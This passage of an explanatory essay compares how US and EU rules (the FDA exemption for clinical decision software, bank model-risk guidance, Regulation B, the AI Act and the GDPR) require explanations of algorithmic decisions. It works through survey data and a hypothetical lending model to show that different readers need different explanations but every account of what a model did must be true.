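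The FDA doesn't allow the exemption for software that supports critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. It also cites automation bias, which it defines to include overlooking a problem because the software gave no alert. The agency believes this bias gets worse when people have to act urgently.

A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid regulation, but not if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alert would presumably be regulated too, whatever reasons it displayed.

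This distinction is sensible because an explanation helps only if the reader has a chance to use it. But having time doesn't guarantee that a review will succeed. The clinicians who followed deliberately biased models in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were reading case descriptions, not treating emergencies.

Under the third criterion, the FDA prefers software that offers clinicians options to software that issues a directive, although it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Miller would welcome this preference, but the results for radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses are a reason for caution.

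### What US banking supervisors expect

Model risk is bank supervisors' term for the danger that a bank will lose money by acting on a bad model. Their main guidance on it from 2011 was a letter, SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced on April 17, 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. All three agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

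The guidance covers both how a model works and how well it performs. To check a model's "conceptual soundness", reviewers examine its design, assumptions and choice of data, and the tests its developers ran. For some models, the agencies accept that using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theoretical construction, so insight into the calculation is one option among several.

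The other check, "outcomes analysis", compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 450 do, the bank should investigate and perhaps rebuild the model. The comparison doesn't show why the prediction was wrong, but reviewers might find the cause in the model's design, for instance if developers trained it only on years when interest rates were low.

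The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can be very risky if people misuse it. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk is a medical example.

The guidance relies on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. The agencies also value questions from business managers who see unexpected results, and want users to understand a model's limitations. They don't specify what a credit officer should see alongside a single application.

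A bank that buys a model may never receive its code or data, but the agencies still expect it to understand the model's design and performance. They leave generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or carry out tasks themselves) out of the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses a conventional model to score loans and a language model to write the reasons, the guidance covers the score but not the written reasons, which the bank's own risk management has to cover. The agencies announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice about the guidance, that they plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

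The guidance is not compulsory. The agencies promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk, which had called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

### Trading explainability for performance

Some regulators worry that strict demands for explanation could keep banks from using useful models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, proposes a compromise.

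They find that most existing guidelines on model risk assume explainability without mentioning it. Directors are supposed to understand a bank's models well enough to challenge them, and validators have to judge whether a design is sound. Complex neural networks may not meet these requirements. The guidelines also call for more scrutiny, and therefore more explanation, of complex models in risky uses, although these models are the hardest to explain.

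SHAP, LIME and similar methods only partly solve this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that their explanations can misdescribe the model and can change drastically after a small change in the data. They add that there is no accepted way to measure whether the explanations are correct. They suggest requiring several methods, since different readers need different things. A customer might learn that a mortgage would have been approved with 15% less debt, while a validator needs to know how the model behaves in general.

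Under the proposed compromise, regulators could first require developers to justify choosing a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. They could then allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". A bank using such a model would have to test its stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight, and be ready to quickly stop using it.

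Regulators would be stricter about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They could restrict such models to certain kinds of loan, or set a minimum for the capital requirement. If the standard calculation gives $100 million and the complex model gives only $60 million, a minimum of 80% of the standard figure would require the bank to hold $80 million, so an undetected error in the model could lower the bank's required capital by no more than $20 million.

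The first step is the stronger part of the proposal, because requiring the comparison would show each bank whether it faces a trade-off between accuracy and readability. In the FICO challenge, a readable model was as accurate as the black boxes, so a lender there would have gained nothing from a waiver. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a Canadian report expressing doubt that complex models always predict better.

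The safeguards in the second step are weaker than they look. Stability tests and monitoring can detect a model that starts behaving differently, but a model that has always underrated the same group of borrowers would pass a stability test. Human oversight helps only if the overseers can recognize the mistake, and experiments with faulty models suggest that they often can't. Capital floors and limits on use are more reliable because they don't require anyone to notice an error.

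Banks face a similar problem with models they buy. In a UK survey that the paper cites, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter than the US agencies, and considers a purchased model unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it.

### Reasons for refused borrowers in the United States

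Unlike the supervisory guidance, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, are binding. They require a US lender to give an applicant the specific principal reasons for refusing credit, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives for denying credit to be factors it actually scored or considered. The lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repaying a loan. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

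The duty thus requires faithfulness but not full transparency. An applicant has no right to the formula or its weights, but the reasons given must be the real ones. The reasons don't have to be actionable. "Length of credit history" is acceptable, although nobody can quickly acquire a longer one.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in circulars of 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms are not exempt, and that they can't choose the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the true one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether a circular still stands before relying on it. In April 2026 the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, including an appendix on legal compliance. Lenders must still give the true reasons despite these withdrawals, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

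### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes special obligations on high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many medical devices that use AI, but not systems that detect financial fraud.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Both articles require only as much insight into the system as the user needs. It is unclear how much that is, partly because the technical standards are late.

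Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they won't cover most systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. A private lender that installed a scoring model in November 2027 could keep using it without complying with either article.

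Article 86 lets people seriously affected by a decision ask the organization that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation, according to Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person made using a system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having a credit officer approve each refusal.

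The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only certain high-risk systems listed in the Act. These include credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. A patient misdiagnosed by a skin classifier therefore couldn't use Article 86 to find out why.

It is unclear whether a refused borrower can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. Under the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, because it isn't in the postponed part of the Act. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in that part, and they don't apply to listed systems until December 2027.

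### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a related right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

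An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the woman who had been scored should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had described its method accurately.

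The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them contest the decision, so they have to be able to understand the explanation. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, could be enough.

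The judges also compared translations of the law. "Meaningful" appears as "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, and as something closer to "important" in Spanish and Polish. The judges treated these senses as complementary. To meet the standard, an explanation must therefore be both true of the model and usable by the person who receives it.

The applicant would still have trouble finding out whether an explanation was true, because a company could give a simple, plausible account that left out the factor that mattered. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming the details are a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests involved. An official could then check a calculation that the applicant never sees.

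The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but lenders can't easily avoid it by buying scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The right may therefore still cover a refusal issued by a credit officer who routinely accepts the score.

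### The view that the right criterion depends on the reader

These rules are consistent with a pluralist view, on which there is no single best criterion for explanations because users have different purposes.

| Rule | Reader | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Clinician | Support for a decision |
| SR 26-2 | Bank's reviewers and managers | Insight into the model, and tested outcomes |
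| Regulation B | Refused borrower | Reasons |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Organization and staff using the system | Insight that supports a decision |
| AI Act, Article 86, and GDPR | Person affected | Reasons |

The best-known evidence for this view comes from two surveys by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022). In these, 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online workers with experience of investing rated the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation from 1 to 5, separately for each of several purposes. The table gives the combined averages for two of these purposes, checking a model for compliance and making a decision with its help.

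| Quality of the explanation | Auditing a model | Supporting a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.66 | 4.22 |
| Open about its own limitations | 4.36 | 4.24 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 4.28 | 3.34 |
| Shows the model's uncertainty | 4.06 | 4.31 |
| Easy to understand | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Helps the user decide what to do next | 3.34 | 3.97 |

People considered faithfulness most important for auditing and uncertainty most important for decision support. One specialist explained that knowing how certain a prediction is lets the user take it "with a grain of salt". The biggest difference between the two uses was in completeness, which people considered much less important for decision support. The specialists answered about five applications, including loans and medical diagnosis, and their answers did not differ significantly by application.

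The surveys give only limited support to the idea that decision-makers can do without faithfulness. Faithfulness ranked third for decision support, less than 0.1 points behind first place. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were small and that opinions may not match behavior, as happened in the experiment with plates of food. The surveys didn't include contesting a decision among their purposes, so we can't infer from them what a refused borrower needs.

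Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights, so that a developer can add up an explanation's scores on all 12 qualities and see which purposes it suits. With their average ratings as weights, an explanation that is completely unfaithful but perfect on the other 11 qualities would score 91% for decision support and 89% for auditing. This is a serious flaw, because an auditor would have no use for such an explanation. Faithfulness works better as a minimum requirement than as one item in a total.

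### One lending model and three readers

A hypothetical lending model shows how far the pluralist view can go. It awards points for four factors, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 60.

| Factor | This applicant | Average for applicants just above 60 | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance relative to limit | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Record of late payments | 20 | 18 | 21 |
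| Length of credit history | 6 | 12 | 16 |
| Debt relative to income | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Total | 48 | 61 | 70 |

The applicant needs to know the main reasons for the refusal. The applicant's largest shortfall compared with people who narrowly passed is in card balance (7 points), followed by credit history (6). Compared with all applicants, the largest is in credit history (10 points), followed by card balance (8). The commentary on Regulation B allows both comparisons. The lender could also tell the applicant that a balance at a quarter of the limit would earn 21 points instead of 8, raising the total score to 61, which is enough to pass. Research on recourse addresses the separate question of whether such advice would make the loan safer.

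The lender should judge the display shown to the credit officer by its helpfulness, because the officer needs to know whether to overrule the score. The most useful fact might be that the card balance is six weeks old, since the applicant may have paid it down since then. If so, a recent statement could turn the refusal into an approval.

To judge whether the model is sound, the validator needs the full table of points and the results for many borrowers, because a single application isn't enough. Suppose the model predicts that 40 of 500 recent immigrants with loans will default, but only 20 do. The validator might conclude that a short credit history is a weaker sign of risk for recent immigrants, and that the model is unfair to them.

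No single explanation would serve the applicant, the officer and the validator. A refusal letter with two reasons wouldn't tell the officer how old the balance is, and would be almost useless to the validator. The full validation report would overwhelm the applicant with detail, and the Court of Justice has ruled that a description of every step isn't an adequate explanation. If everyone got the same explanation, the lender might also keep it vague to stop borrowers from gaming the model, which would make it less useful to the officer.

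Separate explanations avoid these problems but can conflict. If the letter compares the applicant with people who narrowly passed, and the officer's screen compares the applicant with everyone, the letter will list the card balance as the main reason and the screen will list the credit history. Both are correct, but an applicant who calls to dispute the balance may reach an officer who thinks it was secondary. The lender can prevent this by using the same comparison in both.

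A harder problem arises when an explanation for one reader reaches another. Suppose a language model adds a note to the loan officer's screen about the applicant's irregular income, which the scoring model doesn't use. The note might improve the officer's decisions by drawing attention to something important. But if the score determined the refusal and the officer copies the note into the refusal letter, the lender has given the applicant a false reason. The same sentence would be true if the officer had refused the loan because of the income, so the lender needs a record of whether the refusal came from the score or the officer's judgment.

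Pluralists are therefore right that an explanation's form and level of detail should depend on the reader. But any statement about what the model did has to be true whoever the reader is, because the lender can't control who will eventually see it. A readable model makes this easier, since the lender can produce all three explanations from the same table of points. With a black box, the lender would have to check each statement against the model, for example by rerunning the application with a lower card balance.

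The pluralist view also doesn't determine which reader should come first when a lender lacks the resources to serve all three well. US law partly does, because lenders must give applicants reasons, while the guidance for validators is not compulsory. The officer has the weakest claim, since neither Regulation B nor SR 26-2 requires a lender to find out whether explanations help its officers make better loans.
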